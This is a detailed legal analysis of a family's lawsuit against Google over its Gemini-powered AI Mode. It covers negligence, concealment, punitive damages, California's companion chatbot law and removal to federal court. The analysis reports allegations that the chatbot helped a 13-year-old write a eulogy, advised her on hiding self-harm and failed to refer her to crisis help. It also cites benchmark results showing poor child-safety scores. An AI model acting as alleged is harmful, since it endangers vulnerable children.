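The negligent design claim adds the least, because California's courts have said that negligence and strict liability "merge" when a case depends on a design defect. In August 2026 the state Supreme Court repeated in *Gilead* that a negligent design claim requires a defect. If a jury decided that AI Mode's design was not defective, the negligent design claim would normally fail along with the strict liability claim.

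The negligence claim is still worth including in case a judge treats AI Mode as a service. It also makes Google's conduct relevant, so the jury could hear what its engineers knew and how quickly they worked.

Negligent failure to warn is a similar fallback for the warning claim. It may also fit the facts about schools better, because the family can ask what a careful company would have told administrators who had just blocked its other chatbot.

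General negligence is the broadest claim because it covers Google's conduct as well as its product. The family can use it to complain that Google turned the feature on for schools without asking, left parents uninformed and kept chat records from them. California's Civil Code makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which in principle includes the careless rollout of a product that has no defect.

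*Gilead* is Google's best answer to this claim. Patients had taken an HIV drug that damaged their kidneys and bones. They conceded that the drug was not defective, but said that Gilead had unreasonably delayed a safer one to protect its profits. The court ruled for Gilead. It had "significant doubts" that anyone could sue a manufacturer for negligence over a product without a defect, and Chief Justice Guerrero, writing separately, would have ruled out such claims altogether. Groban also worried that a car maker could be sued for not adding automatic braking sooner to a car that was already reasonably safe. Google will say that the complaint about a missing off switch is the same sort.

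The comparison has limits. Emma's parents do not concede that AI Mode was safe. Gibson Dunn's *California Supreme Court Rejects a “Duty to Innovate” for Drug Manufacturers* points out that the court's reasoning depended heavily on the fact that the alternative drug had not finished human testing or won approval. Gilead had projected that bringing its second drug to market would cost about $100 million, and the work took another five years once it resumed. A switch for AI Mode would not have needed a regulator's permission and presumably would have cost a very small fraction of that amount.

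Google also has trouble combining *Gilead* with its other main argument, that AI Mode is not a product. The requirement to prove a defect comes from product liability law. If a judge agrees that AI Mode is not a product, Google will find it harder to insist that the family must prove a product defect, and the ordinary duty of care may apply instead. Google's lawyers can argue both positions in the alternative, and probably will, but a judge who accepts one has less reason to accept the other.

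Even if the doubts about defects raised in *Gilead* do not apply, a court can excuse a whole category of defendants from the duty of care. It considers how foreseeable the harm was, how closely the conduct led to it, moral blame, the prevention of future harm, the burden on defendants and the availability of insurance. The connection is much closer here, where the software was writing directly to the child, than in *Gilead*, where the supposed harm depended on future trials, regulators and doctors. Moral blame is also easier to find where a defendant knows of a hidden danger or profits from a risk it controls. The burden on Google would be modest if the family asked only for a switch, but greater if it asked Google to watch every student's conversations.

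The demand for an alert is also much weaker if Google merely failed to rescue a child who was already in danger. California generally imposes a duty of care on someone who created a risk or made a person's position worse, not on everyone who might have helped. If Gemini pushed Emma towards suicide, Google may have had a duty to limit the damage, perhaps by alerting someone. The claim is weakest for the "Funeral" document, because Google Docs only stored what Emma wrote, and nobody suggests that it made her ill.

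### Emotional distress

Negligent infliction of emotional distress lets a person recover damages for serious psychological harm without a physical injury. This matters because Emma survived, and much of the harm her family describes is psychological. She would have to show that Google owed her a duty of care, breached it and caused her serious distress, which California courts define as distress an ordinary, reasonable person could not cope with. Her emergency psychiatric evaluation and weekly therapy are good evidence of such distress. In *Gilead*, the court noted that doubts about whether an injury is real arise mainly when a plaintiff claims only intangible harm, so Emma's medical records will matter more than they would for a physical injury.

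The emotional distress claim appears to be Emma's alone. EdTech Law Center writes that "Emma brings claims" and includes emotional distress among them, but also says that her parents bring the lawsuit. Law360 describes the plaintiffs as a couple. These descriptions are consistent, because a 13-year-old normally needs an adult to conduct a lawsuit for her. None of the published accounts mentions a separate claim for the parents' own distress.

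If they did add one, they would face stricter rules. Under *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), a close relative can recover for witnessing an injury only if they are present when it happens and aware that it is hurting the victim. Emma's mother was away from home and watched the suicide note appear on a screen. Distance alone might not defeat her claim, because in *Ko v. Maxim Healthcare Services* (2020) a California appeal court allowed a claim by parents who had watched a live video feed of a caregiver abusing their son.

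The alleged injury came from months of conversations that neither parent knew about, and the note she saw was arguably its result. In *Bird v. Saenz* (2002), the state Supreme Court rejected claims by relatives who had seen the consequences of a surgical mistake but not the mistake itself. Emma's parents could answer that the crisis was still unfolding that evening and that her father had to step in to stop it. This is a fair argument, but *Bird* makes it hard to win.

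Google's best answer to Emma's own claim is that it duplicates the others. If Google owed her no duty of care, or met that duty, this claim fails with the rest of the negligence case. If she wins on negligence, she can recover for her distress through that claim and cannot collect for it twice.

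## The claim that Google rushed out an unsafe model and concealed the danger

The negligence claims can succeed if Google merely should have known that AI Mode was dangerous for a child in distress. The family also makes the more serious accusation that Google's leaders knew and went ahead anyway. That accusation is the basis of the fraud claim and could also support punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish the defendant.

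### The December 2025 release

The complaint alleges that Google rushed out Gemini 3 Flash months ahead of schedule, according to Bot Mutiny. EdTech Law Center alleges that Google did so to gain ground on competitors, and that executives knew this was the company's most dangerous model yet. The center names Sundar Pichai and Sergey Brin.

Neither the lawyers' press release nor Bot Mutiny's summary gives the model's original release date or mentions an email, meeting or witness that would show what either man knew. In the press release, the sentence about their knowledge directly follows test results from outside Google. Those results came out after the model's release, though a reader could easily take them as proof of what the men knew.

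Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash*, a page from a research organisation that tracks AI models, shows that Google released another model on 18 November, Anthropic released one on 24 November and OpenAI released one on 11 December, all in the weeks before Gemini 3 Flash came out on 17 December. OpenAI's model scored higher than Gemini 3 Flash on Epoch AI's general index of ability. Google therefore had a reason to hurry, but that doesn't show that it skipped a safety test. A company can also bring a launch forward because the work is finished.

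The date also limits what the family can blame on this model. 凤凰网 reports that Emma first came across AI Mode in autumn 2025, so an older model presumably wrote the replies she read before 17 December.

### How KORA tests a model

The test results come from KORA, a project that measures how safely AI models talk to children. Emma's lawyers describe it as independent and non-profit. Anyone can inspect its software and rerun the tests.

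KORA uses AI at every stage. One model invents situations that a child might bring to a chatbot, varying the risk and the child's age and motive. Another plays the child in a three-exchange conversation with the model under test. A judge model then grades the conversation as failing, adequate or exemplary. By default, OpenAI's models write the scenarios and do the grading, while DeepSeek, a Chinese model, plays the child.

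Google could object that a competitor's software scored its models, but the results show no obvious favouritism. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that Anthropic's models had a median score of 75% and OpenAI's only 55%, with Google's lower than both. A better objection is that no children took part in the tests.

### The 33% and 7% figures

According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites KORA for the claims that Gemini 3 Flash scored 33% lower on safety than its predecessor and handled teenagers' mental health appropriately 7% of the time. Neither figure is in Herlin's article or in KORA's description of its method. They may come from the more detailed results on KORA's website, but for now they are best treated as the family's figures.

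Herlin found that Google's Gemini 3 models did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash, which supports the direction of the first claim. The size of the drop is harder to interpret. A 33% drop could be a fall from 60 to 40, which would mean a fairly safe model had become mediocre, or a fall from 15 to 10, which would mean a bad model had become slightly worse.

The 7% figure would be very poor even for this test, on which the 32 models averaged 28% for handling mental health. KORA's standard set has 80 scenarios for each risk and age group, so 7% would mean the model handled about six of 80 conversations appropriately. A model that usually coped well would not score that low by chance alone. But if "appropriately" covers only exemplary grades, many of the other conversations may have been acceptable. If it covers both adequate and exemplary grades, the model failed 93% of the time.

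The lawyers' press release has a similar problem. It says Gemini 3 Flash failed dozens of KORA's measures of how badly a model handles young people's mental health, and passed just three. But KORA tests only 25 or 26 risks in total, depending on the version, and most of them have nothing to do with mental health. The lawyers may have counted each age group and each aspect of the model's behaviour separately. KORA's documentation also doesn't say how many failed conversations make a failing mark for a whole risk, so somebody had to choose a cutoff, and Google's expert witness could challenge the resulting count at trial.

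### What the tests leave out

KORA's model tests did not cover AI Mode. Those tests send messages to the bare model. KORA says it tests apps separately, through the screen a child would see and with the app's own filters in place. The crisis features Google describes could have made AI Mode safer than the bare model, or AI Mode's web searches could have given it more harmful material to repeat.

KORA also tested every model twice, once normally and once after telling it that it was talking to a child of a given age. All 32 models scored higher when told the age, by 26 points on average overall and by 14 on psychological and emotional safety. Google treated students on school accounts as under 18 by default. If it passed that information to AI Mode, KORA's standard score probably understates how safe the product was. If it didn't, the family can argue to a jury that doing so was another cheap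 design change available to Google.

KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, which covers its later tests of 11 apps, acknowledges that its short conversations miss the effects of weeks of use and that a low score is "not proof of harm to any one child". The short conversations both help and hurt Emma's case, because a model that fails within three messages might well do worse over three months, but KORA didn't measure that.

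Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* reports on a self-harm test in which Gemini 3 Flash made critical errors in 20% of 50 responses and the larger Gemini 3 Pro made none. This supports the family's view that Google had a safer model available. However, the later Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed 20% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 18%, a difference of one response, so Gemini 3 Flash was not uniquely unsafe on this test.

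Common Sense Media tested AI Mode itself with more than 2,600 searches from accounts set up for children of 11 and 15, and gave Search's AI features its lowest rating, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026). This is the most relevant product test so far, but the results came out in July 2026, four months after Emma's crisis, and Google may have changed the software in between.

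### What Google could have known in December

Herlin's article has no date, but she cites a survey from February 2026 and expects a new version of the benchmark in early May. KORA therefore published these results at least six weeks after Google released the model, so Pichai and Brin cannot have read them beforehand.

KORA's results, like a crash test run after a car has gone on sale, can show that the product was dangerous. They can also show that Google would have found the problem if it had looked, which helps a negligence claim. They cannot show that Google did look, or that anyone told its chief executive. The results would be much stronger evidence if Google had run similar tests before the launch and got similar results.

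Some public warnings came before the release. In April 2025, OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) collected news reports that the earlier model had become less safe. If so, Google knew that a new version could be less safe than the last, and the 33% drop was from a model that had already been criticised. In September, Common Sense Media's *Google’s Gemini Platforms for Kids and Teens Pose Risks Despite Added Filters* (2025) rated Gemini's versions for children and teenagers "High Risk" and reported that they failed to recognise serious mental health symptoms.

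The most relevant warning came in November, when Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) found that chatbots often gave suitable, scripted replies to a single clear message about mental health, but that their safeguards weakened as the conversation went on. The family says much the same thing happened to Emma a few weeks later. None of these warnings was about Gemini 3 Flash or AI Mode, so they show that Google had notice of a general problem but don't show that its executives knew this model was worse.

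Google's own safety results would be better evidence. When AI companies release a model, they often publish a model card, a technical summary that may compare its safety scores with the previous version's. If the card for Gemini 3 Flash showed a decline, at least the people who wrote it knew. But it would also be harder to argue that Google concealed the decline, since Google would have published it. The family will want the unpublished material more: the original launch schedule, the test results, and whatever information the people who approved the release had. They may struggle to question Pichai under oath, because courts often protect top executives from depositions unless they know something that lower-ranking staff don't.

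What Google learned after the release also counts, because the company kept supplying AI Mode to Emma every day. Common Sense Media's *Gemini K–12* (2026), dated 9 January, rated the schools version of Gemini a high risk and objected that administrators could not turn off its mental health support. If that report reached the right people at Google, they had more than two months to act before Emma's crisis. The family may find it easier to prove that Google ignored a warning in January than that it knew of the danger in December.

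### The elements of fraudulent concealment

For fraudulent concealment, California law requires the family to prove that:

- Google hid an important fact.
- It had a duty to disclose that fact.
- It hid the fact deliberately, intending to deceive.
- The people it deceived did not know the fact and would have acted differently if they had.
- The concealment caused harm.

The duty to disclose is likely to be the hardest to prove, because a company does not commit fraud just by staying silent about its product's faults. California courts find a duty where the defendant has a relationship of special trust with the plaintiff. They also find one where the parties have dealt with each other and the defendant alone knew the undisclosed fact, actively hid it, or told a half-truth.

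*Bigler-Engler v. Breg* (2017) is a bad precedent for the family. A cooling device badly injured a teenager who used it after knee surgery. She had got it through her surgeon's practice, and the appeal court threw out her concealment claim against the manufacturer because the two had never dealt with each other. Google can argue that it dealt with Emma's school and not with Emma. Her lawyers can answer that she had a Google account and exchanged thousands of messages with Google's software, which is much more contact than a patient has with the maker of a cooling device. They can also cite *Dhital v. Nissan* (2022), in which another appeal court let car buyers sue the manufacturer for concealment although they had bought from a dealer.

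The family's best route looks like arguing that Google told a half-truth. Google told school administrators that they could easily switch off the Gemini app. If it did not add that students could still talk to a Gemini model through Search, a school could reasonably have concluded that it had dealt with the problem. This argument doesn't depend on what Pichai knew about any safety test. Its weakness is that any administrator could see the AI Mode button, so it is hard to argue that Google hid this access.

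The claim belongs to Emma, but it is mainly her parents and her school who would have acted differently if Google had disclosed the danger. Google may argue that it can't have defrauded Emma by concealing something from other people. Her lawyers would have to persuade the judge that a 13-year-old relies on adults to make these decisions, so deceiving them harms her.

### Pleading fraud in federal court

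Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires plaintiffs in federal court to give more detail for fraud than for other claims. They must state the specific circumstances of the fraud, which judges usually summarise as the who, what, when, where and how. In *Kearns v. Ford* (2009), the federal appeal court that covers California applied this rule to concealment too, and rejected a car buyer's claim because he had not said which advertisements he had seen or relied on.

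The rule is less strict about states of mind, so the family can allege in general terms that Pichai and Brin knew of the danger if the other facts make this plausible. The allegation that the release came "months ahead of schedule" would help if the complaint gives the original date and explains how the lawyers learned it. An allegation that rests only on KORA would not help, because of when KORA published. To allege a half-truth, the family should identify the guide or sales message that the school received, who received it and what Google left out.

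Many judges relax the rule somewhat for concealment claims, because a plaintiff can't give the time and place of a statement the company never made. If the judge still finds the claim too vague, the judge will probably let the plaintiff rewrite it.

### The student chat records

The family alleges that Google suppresses student chat records. 凤凰网 reports a narrower version of the claim, that Google did not give parents the complete records.

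The difference matters because part of Emma's record has survived. The lawyers' press release quotes her messages but only paraphrases Gemini's replies. The surviving record may include only what she typed, or the lawyers may have held the replies for the complaint. If the family doesn't have the replies, Google's servers may be the only place to find them, and the lawyers will have asked Google early on not to delete anything.

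The fraud allegation has a gap, because withholding a transcript is not the same as hiding that a product is dangerous. If Google told schools in its instructions that they could not see AI Mode conversations, it disclosed the limit, even if the policy was bad. The family would need to show that Google led schools to expect fuller records, or removed records to stop adults from noticing harm. It would also need to show that the records would have made a difference. The school is a stronger example of this than Emma's parents, because it already paid for software that monitored what students wrote, while her parents could not have asked to see conversations they did not know she was having.

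Google can reasonably argue that the policy protects children's privacy by keeping fewer records of their conversations and showing them to fewer people. Common Sense Media credited the schools version of Gemini with strong privacy protections in the same report that rated it a high risk. That argument would look much weaker if Google turned out to be keeping the transcripts while denying them to parents.

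FERPA, a federal student privacy law, complicates this defense because it gives parents a right to inspect their child's education records, including those a company holds for a school. It is debatable whether a student's chats with a search engine count as education records. The US Supreme Court also held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that families cannot sue under FERPA, so they would use the law mainly to argue that Google owed parents some disclosure.

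### Punitive damages

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows punitive damages only where there is malice, oppression or fraud. Even serious carelessness is not enough. Malice includes despicable conduct by someone who knows that it endangers other people and consciously disregards the danger. Fraud includes deliberate concealment, so the facts that would prove the concealment claim could also support punitive damages.

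The statute explains why the complaint names two of Google's most senior people. A corporation pays punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a managing agent (someone with real authority over company policy) took part in the wrongdoing, authorised it or approved it afterwards. An email in which an engineer called the model unsafe would help prove negligence, but for punitive damages the family would have to show that the warning reached someone like Pichai, or that a senior manager with power over the launch ignored it.

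Punitive damages also require a higher standard of proof. The family must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence. If the jurors thought it about 60% likely that a senior executive knew of the danger and hid it, they could find Google liable for concealment, which requires only a likelihood above 50%, but should refuse punitive damages.

The classic example of enough evidence for punitive damages is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), in which a 13-year-old boy was severely burned when a Ford Pinto caught fire after a collision. The court called the Pinto "a rush project", which is close to what Emma's parents say about Gemini 3 Flash. But Ford was liable for punitive damages because its own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable and senior managers went ahead without cheap fixes, not because it had hurried. The trial judge cut the jury's punitive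 award from $125 million to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld.

Emma's parents have so far made public evidence that Google rushed the model's release and had a cheap fix available. They have not produced internal tests showing that Google knew of the danger. Even if they find such tests, the US Supreme Court's ruling in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) makes it hard to defend punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation. If Emma were awarded $1 million for her injuries, punitive damages would probably have to stay below $10 million.

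## The claim under California's companion chatbot law

The last of the family's eight claims is under California's companion chatbot law, which gives specific duties to companies that run certain chatbots and lets people sue if a breach injures them. This claim does not depend on what Google's executives knew, but the family must first show that AI Mode, which is part of a search engine, is a companion chatbot. No court seems to have published a ruling on what the law means, so both sides must argue mostly from its wording. A federal judge would have to predict how California's Supreme Court would read it.

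### What the law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 243, on 13 October 2025. Its text, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and can meet its users' social needs, "including by exhibiting anthropomorphic features and being able to sustain a relationship" over several interactions. Anthropomorphic features are those that make software seem human, such as calling itself "I".

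The definition excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game bots that can discuss only the game, and stand-alone voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotions.

The law calls the company that offers the chatbot its operator, and gives it these duties:

| Duty | Who benefits | How it bears on Emma's case |
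|---|---|---|
| Say that the chatbot is not human, if a reasonable person would be misled | All users | Very little, since Emma called it "ai" in her own messages. |
| Maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, refer users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol | All users | This is the core of the claim. |
| Disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors | All users | A missing notice is easy to prove but hard to connect to her injury. |
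| Disclose that the user is talking to AI, give a break reminder at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content | Users the operator knows are minors | The break reminder could matter, because her sessions allegedly ran late into the night. |
| Report crisis referrals and protocols to the state every year from July 2027 | The public | None. |

These duties add to those under other laws, so Google could not defeat the negligence claims just by showing that it had complied with the chatbot law. A breach could help the family prove negligence, because California courts presume carelessness when a defendant violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to the kind of person it was meant to protect.

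### Whether AI Mode fits the definition

AI Mode clearly has a natural language interface. Google would struggle to deny that the replies are adaptive and human-like, since they are written in ordinary sentences and take account of what the user typed earlier in the session. Emma allegedly received advice on a eulogy, which would fall outside any argument by Google that a summary of web pages with links is not very human.

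The law does not define "social needs", but its definition of a companion chatbot depends on what the chatbot can do, not what its maker built it for. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, conclude that the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. Before Newsom signed the bill, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the definition might cover more than intended, including virtual assistants.

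Emma's use of AI Mode is the family's best evidence of what it could do. In a message that EdTech Law Center quotes, she told it that she was probably severely depressed "but no one knows". Confiding something she had told nobody else looks like a social use of the software. Google can reply that people have long typed secrets into search boxes, and that Emma herself described her habit as asking random questions. But in the same message she also wrote about yapping with AI, which sounds less like searching.

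Gemini's replies matter more than Emma's messages. A reply saying that Gemini cared about Emma would be an anthropomorphic feature, but a list of symptoms with links would not. The lawyers have not published any of the replies word for word.

The family can cite the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), which says, "General purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can also be companion chatbots." It reasons that many such systems write in the first person, use emotional language, flatter users and can recall earlier chats. But it analyzes a later bill and was written in July 2026, so it is weak evidence of what legislators meant in 2025. It also discusses these models in general, and AI Mode on a student's account may not have been able to recall earlier chats.

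That is Google's strongest argument. Under its April 2026 instructions for AI Mode, only adults could get answers that draw on past activity. If the same limit applied that winter, AI Mode may have begun each session with Emma without any information from the last one, which would make it harder to show that it sustained a relationship with her. Eichen and Leong treat the ability to recall past interactions as necessary. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that California's definition, unlike New York's, does not mention keeping a user's history, and so is slightly broader.

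The family could argue that every message and reply is an "interaction". Memory within one long conversation would then be enough, and AI Mode had that. But the law also requires break reminders every three hours during "continuing companion chatbot interactions", which suggests that one interaction can be a whole session.

A better argument relies on the words "including by", which normally introduce examples, so a chatbot might meet social needs without remembering anyone. Google would answer that the legislature joined the two features with "and" because a companion chatbot needs both, and that otherwise almost any fluent chatbot would count as one.

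The family's claim would be much stronger if Emma could reopen a conversation from the day before and continue it. But the family itself alleges that Google denies student accounts the full transcripts that other users get, which may mean she couldn't.

Google could also rely on the exclusion for bots used only for "productivity and analysis related to source information", which fairly describes a tool that searches the web and summarises what it finds. The family would stress the word "only" and add that the phrase appears in a list of mostly business uses. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the exclusions as covering transactional or utility-focused bots, and says that a bot's purpose does not decide the matter if no exclusion applies. Google could reasonably reply that "only" should not be read too strictly, because a bank's help bot surely does not become a companion when one lonely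 customer confides in it.

The family's reading is plausible, but the question of memory makes it very uncertain. The claim is more likely to survive a motion to dismiss than to succeed at trial, where Google could use its records to show what information AI Mode retained and how it responded to Emma.

### Whether Google broke the law

If AI Mode is a companion chatbot, the next dispute is over what it means to maintain a protocol. Google says Search's AI features show crisis hotline details. It can argue that the law requires a company to have a protocol, not to guarantee that it works every time.

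The legislative history gives this some support. In 2025 another bill, AB 1064, would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm. Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products, according to the Assembly committee. SB 243 was the milder law, and Google will argue that the family is asking the courts to impose what the vetoed bill would have required.

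But the family has the stronger argument on the text. The law requires a protocol "for preventing the production" of suicide and self-harm content, and a hotline referral is only one thing the protocol must include. A company that showed a hotline number but let its chatbot keep helping a child plan her suicide would hardly have a protocol for preventing such content. To prove that this happened, the family will need Google's internal rules for AI Mode as well as the chats. They can already check whether Google published details of a protocol, but a failure to publish would not by itself have injured Emma.

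To rely on the duties to known minors, Emma must also prove that Google knew she was a minor. Google treated school users as under 18 by default, but it could call this a cautious assumption, since the default would also cover a teacher whose account nobody had updated. Emma also told the chatbot "i am a teen". That could describe an 18-year-old, but the message and the school account together make it hard for Google to say that it didn't know.

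The family might also cite SB 300, another 2026 bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it as changing the threshold to "actual knowledge" that a user is a minor. That change could imply that the current word, "knows", requires less, but a proposal to amend a law is weak evidence of what the law already means.

Even if Google knew Emma's age, only the break reminder requirement seems likely to support her claim. She would have to show that a session lasted at least three hours, that no reminder appeared and that one would have made a difference. A reminder might have helped, since she was already asking how to stop, but she might also have clicked past it.

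### The months the law can reach

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. California courts presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier events unless the legislature clearly says otherwise, and SB 243 contains no such statement. The family can therefore use this claim for the 76 days from 1 January to the alert on 17 March, but not for Emma's first encounter with AI Mode or her heavy use in December.

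Most of the worst allegations seem to fall within those 76 days, including the "Funeral" document and the thousands of messages a month. Her lawyers have not publicly dated her questions about suicide or the advice on hiding her self-harm, so the chat logs will be needed to establish which of these came after New Year.

The family's lawyers say that a severe psychological crisis began in December, so Google can argue that the injury came before the law took effect. The family's answer is that an illness can start in one month and become far worse in the next. They would then have to separate the harm done after 1 January from the earlier harm, because they could recover only for the later part under this statute, though their other claims have no such cutoff.

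The duties apply to running a companion chatbot, and Google was still running AI Mode in January, so it does not matter that Google released Gemini 3 Flash two weeks before the law took effect.

### The 2026 amendment

Newsom signed a second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, and it would fit Emma's case much better than the first. According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), which reproduces the text, operators that allow children to use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from trying to diagnose a child, discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a health concern, or encouraging a child to hide their chatbot use. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can use the chatbot for no more than an hour in one sitting and two hours a day. If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent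 or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

These duties begin on 1 July 2027, more than 15 months after Emma's crisis, so she cannot sue for breaches of them. Google may use them against her by arguing that legislators would not have needed to add a rule about diagnosis in 2026 if the 2025 law already had one.

Adam's Law also threatens part of Emma's existing claim. From 1 January 2027, it deletes SB 243's duties to known minors, and it has no clause preserving pending lawsuits. In *Governing Board v. Mann* (1977), California's Supreme Court said that repealing a statute without such a clause generally ends pending cases that rest only on that statute, unless the rights have already vested. Google could therefore ask the judge in early 2027 to dismiss the break reminder claim. Emma's lawyers could answer that the legislature replaced these duties with stronger ones and did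 not mean to forgive old breaches, but the new duties start six months after the old ones are deleted.

SB 243 still requires a suicide protocol and a notice about minors, and it still provides a right to sue. Its definition of a companion chatbot also remains in force, and Adam's Law adopts that definition for its own rules.

### Whether it protects a user in North Carolina

An operator is anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available "to a user in the state", meaning California. Google makes AI Mode available there, so it is an operator if AI Mode is covered. The protocol duty refers to "users" without limiting them to California, and any "person" injured by a violation can sue. Read literally, the law therefore also protects an operator's users outside California.

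Google will argue that the California legislature meant to protect Californians. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes the law as applying to companies that serve users in California, but this concerns which companies the law covers, not who can sue them.

California courts also presume that state laws do not govern conduct outside the state, so much depends on where the violation took place. In *Diamond Multimedia v. Superior Court* (1999), the state Supreme Court let investors from other states sue under a California securities law because the alleged stock manipulation had happened in California. In *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), it refused to apply California's unfair competition law to overtime that nonresidents had worked in other states, because the unlawful act was the failure to pay them rather than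 the employer's decision in California not to pay.

Emma's lawyers should therefore describe the violation as Google's failure, at its California headquarters, to maintain a proper protocol. Google will describe it as a conversation on a laptop in Charlotte. The statute supports both descriptions, because it forbids the chatbot to engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol. The literal wording gives the family a respectable argument, but the question of where the violation took place could end the claim even if AI Mode is a companion chatbot. The judge may separately have to decide whether California or North Carolina law governs the dispute.

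### What counts as one violation

A successful plaintiff receives actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Skadden warned of "potentially steep damages". The law does not define a violation, so the amount depends largely on how a court counts violations.

In a hypothetical case, a student mentions suicide in 1,200 messages across 50 conversations, all after the law took effect. The chatbot never refers her to a crisis service, and a jury puts her actual damages at $400,000.

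| What the court counts as one violation (hypothetical) | Violations | At $1,000 each | What she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lack of a proper protocol | 1 | $1,000 | $400,000 |
| Each conversation without a referral | 50 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Each message without a referral | 1,200 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million |

In this example, the count makes no difference until it passes 400. If the jury found only $20,000 in actual damages, perhaps because most of the harm had come before January, the count would matter much sooner, and counting by conversation would more than double what she received.

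The duty to maintain a protocol sounds like a single obligation, which favours the lowest count of violations, but the duty to refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts arises each time she does so, and that could raise the count. Google could cite *People v. Superior Court (Jayhill)* (1973), in which the state Supreme Court counted one violation for each customer whom encyclopedia sellers had misled, rather than one for each false statement. That case concerned penalties sought by the state under different laws, but a judge wary of imposing a penalty for every message would probably find its approach attractive.

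A more dependable benefit is that the statute lets Emma recover reasonable lawyers' fees, which American plaintiffs usually pay themselves even when they win.

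## Removal to federal court and the choice between California and North Carolina law

The family filed in a California state court, but Law360's report suggests that the case moved to federal court two days later, on 4 November. The federal court will still apply state law, so the choice between California and North Carolina law matters more than the move. The family can argue all eight claims under California law, but under North Carolina law three would be unavailable, and four more could fail completely if a jury found Emma even slightly at fault.

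### Who removed the case, and on what ground

Only a defendant can remove a case from state to federal court, so Google LLC, Alphabet or both must have removed this one. Press coverage has not made clear the ground for removal, which judge has the case or whether Emma's lawyers have asked for a remand to state court.

Removal is usually based on either a federal question or diversity of citizenship. A federal question means that the plaintiff's claim arises under federal law. Diversity requires that the opposing parties come from different states and that more than $75,000 is at stake.

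Google (2026) relied on a federal question in its notice of removal in *Greene v. Google*, another suit that began in state court in Santa Clara County. That ground is very unlikely to work against Emma, because all eight of her claims rest on state law. Google will presumably defend itself with Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for content supplied by others. But under *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1908), a defendant cannot remove a case just because it has a federal defense.

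Diversity jurisdiction is a much better basis for removal. Emma lives in North Carolina. Alphabet is a citizen of both Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Google LLC is a limited liability company, so it takes the citizenship of its owner. That owner, a holding company Alphabet controls, is also a citizen of Delaware and California. A claim for months of psychological injury to a child easily exceeds the $75,000 threshold.

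The speed of the removal also suggests that it was based on diversity. In *Greene*, Google waited 38 days after the plaintiff filed. A defendant normally has 30 days to remove a case after it is served, or formally given the complaint and summons. It has no reason to hurry if it relies on a federal question, but a company sued in its home state has a strong reason to hurry if it wants to rely on diversity.

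### Removal before service

Diversity jurisdiction exists mainly to protect outsiders from local bias. A company sued in its own state doesn't need that protection, so 28 U.S.C. § 1441(b)(2) bars removal based on diversity if any defendant "properly joined and served" is a citizen of the state where the plaintiff sued. Google and Alphabet are both citizens of California, so the removal broke this rule if Emma's lawyers had already served either of them.

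The words "and served" leave a loophole because a company that monitors court filings can remove a new suit within hours, before anyone delivers the papers. Lawyers call this snap removal.

Judges disagree about whether a local defendant may remove a case before it has been served. Those who allow it rely on the statute's literal wording, under which a defendant nobody has served is not a "served" defendant. At least three federal appeal courts have accepted this reading, beginning with the Third Circuit in *Encompass Insurance v. Stone Mansion* (2018). Judges on the other side say that Congress added the words to stop plaintiffs from naming a local defendant just to block removal and then never serving it. They see no sense in letting a local company escape the rule by removing the case before the plaintiff can serve it.

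The text favours Google, but Emma's case does little to justify the practice. Diversity jurisdiction is supposed to protect outsiders, but every defendant here is local, and the outsiders are the family, who chose the state court.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states, has not settled the point. It considered a related question in *Casola v. Dexcom* (2024). Users of a glucose monitor had submitted complaints electronically to a California court, and Dexcom, a San Diego company, removed the cases before the court clerk had processed them. The trial judge sent them back to state court. The Ninth Circuit dismissed Dexcom's appeal because the law bars appeals from most remand orders, and it treated a removal as ineffective if it comes before the state court has officially filed the complaint. It left open what happens when a company removes a case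 after the official filing but before service. Trial judges in northern California have ruled both ways on that question.

If Google removed Emma's case on 4 November based on diversity, its lawyers were probably trying to act before the family served the papers, a tactic called snap removal. But two days is long enough to serve a large company, since an employee of the law firm can hand the papers to the company's appointed agent. Lawyers who specialise in suing technology companies also know about snap removal. If the family's lawyers served Google before it removed the case, the court file should contain a proof of service.

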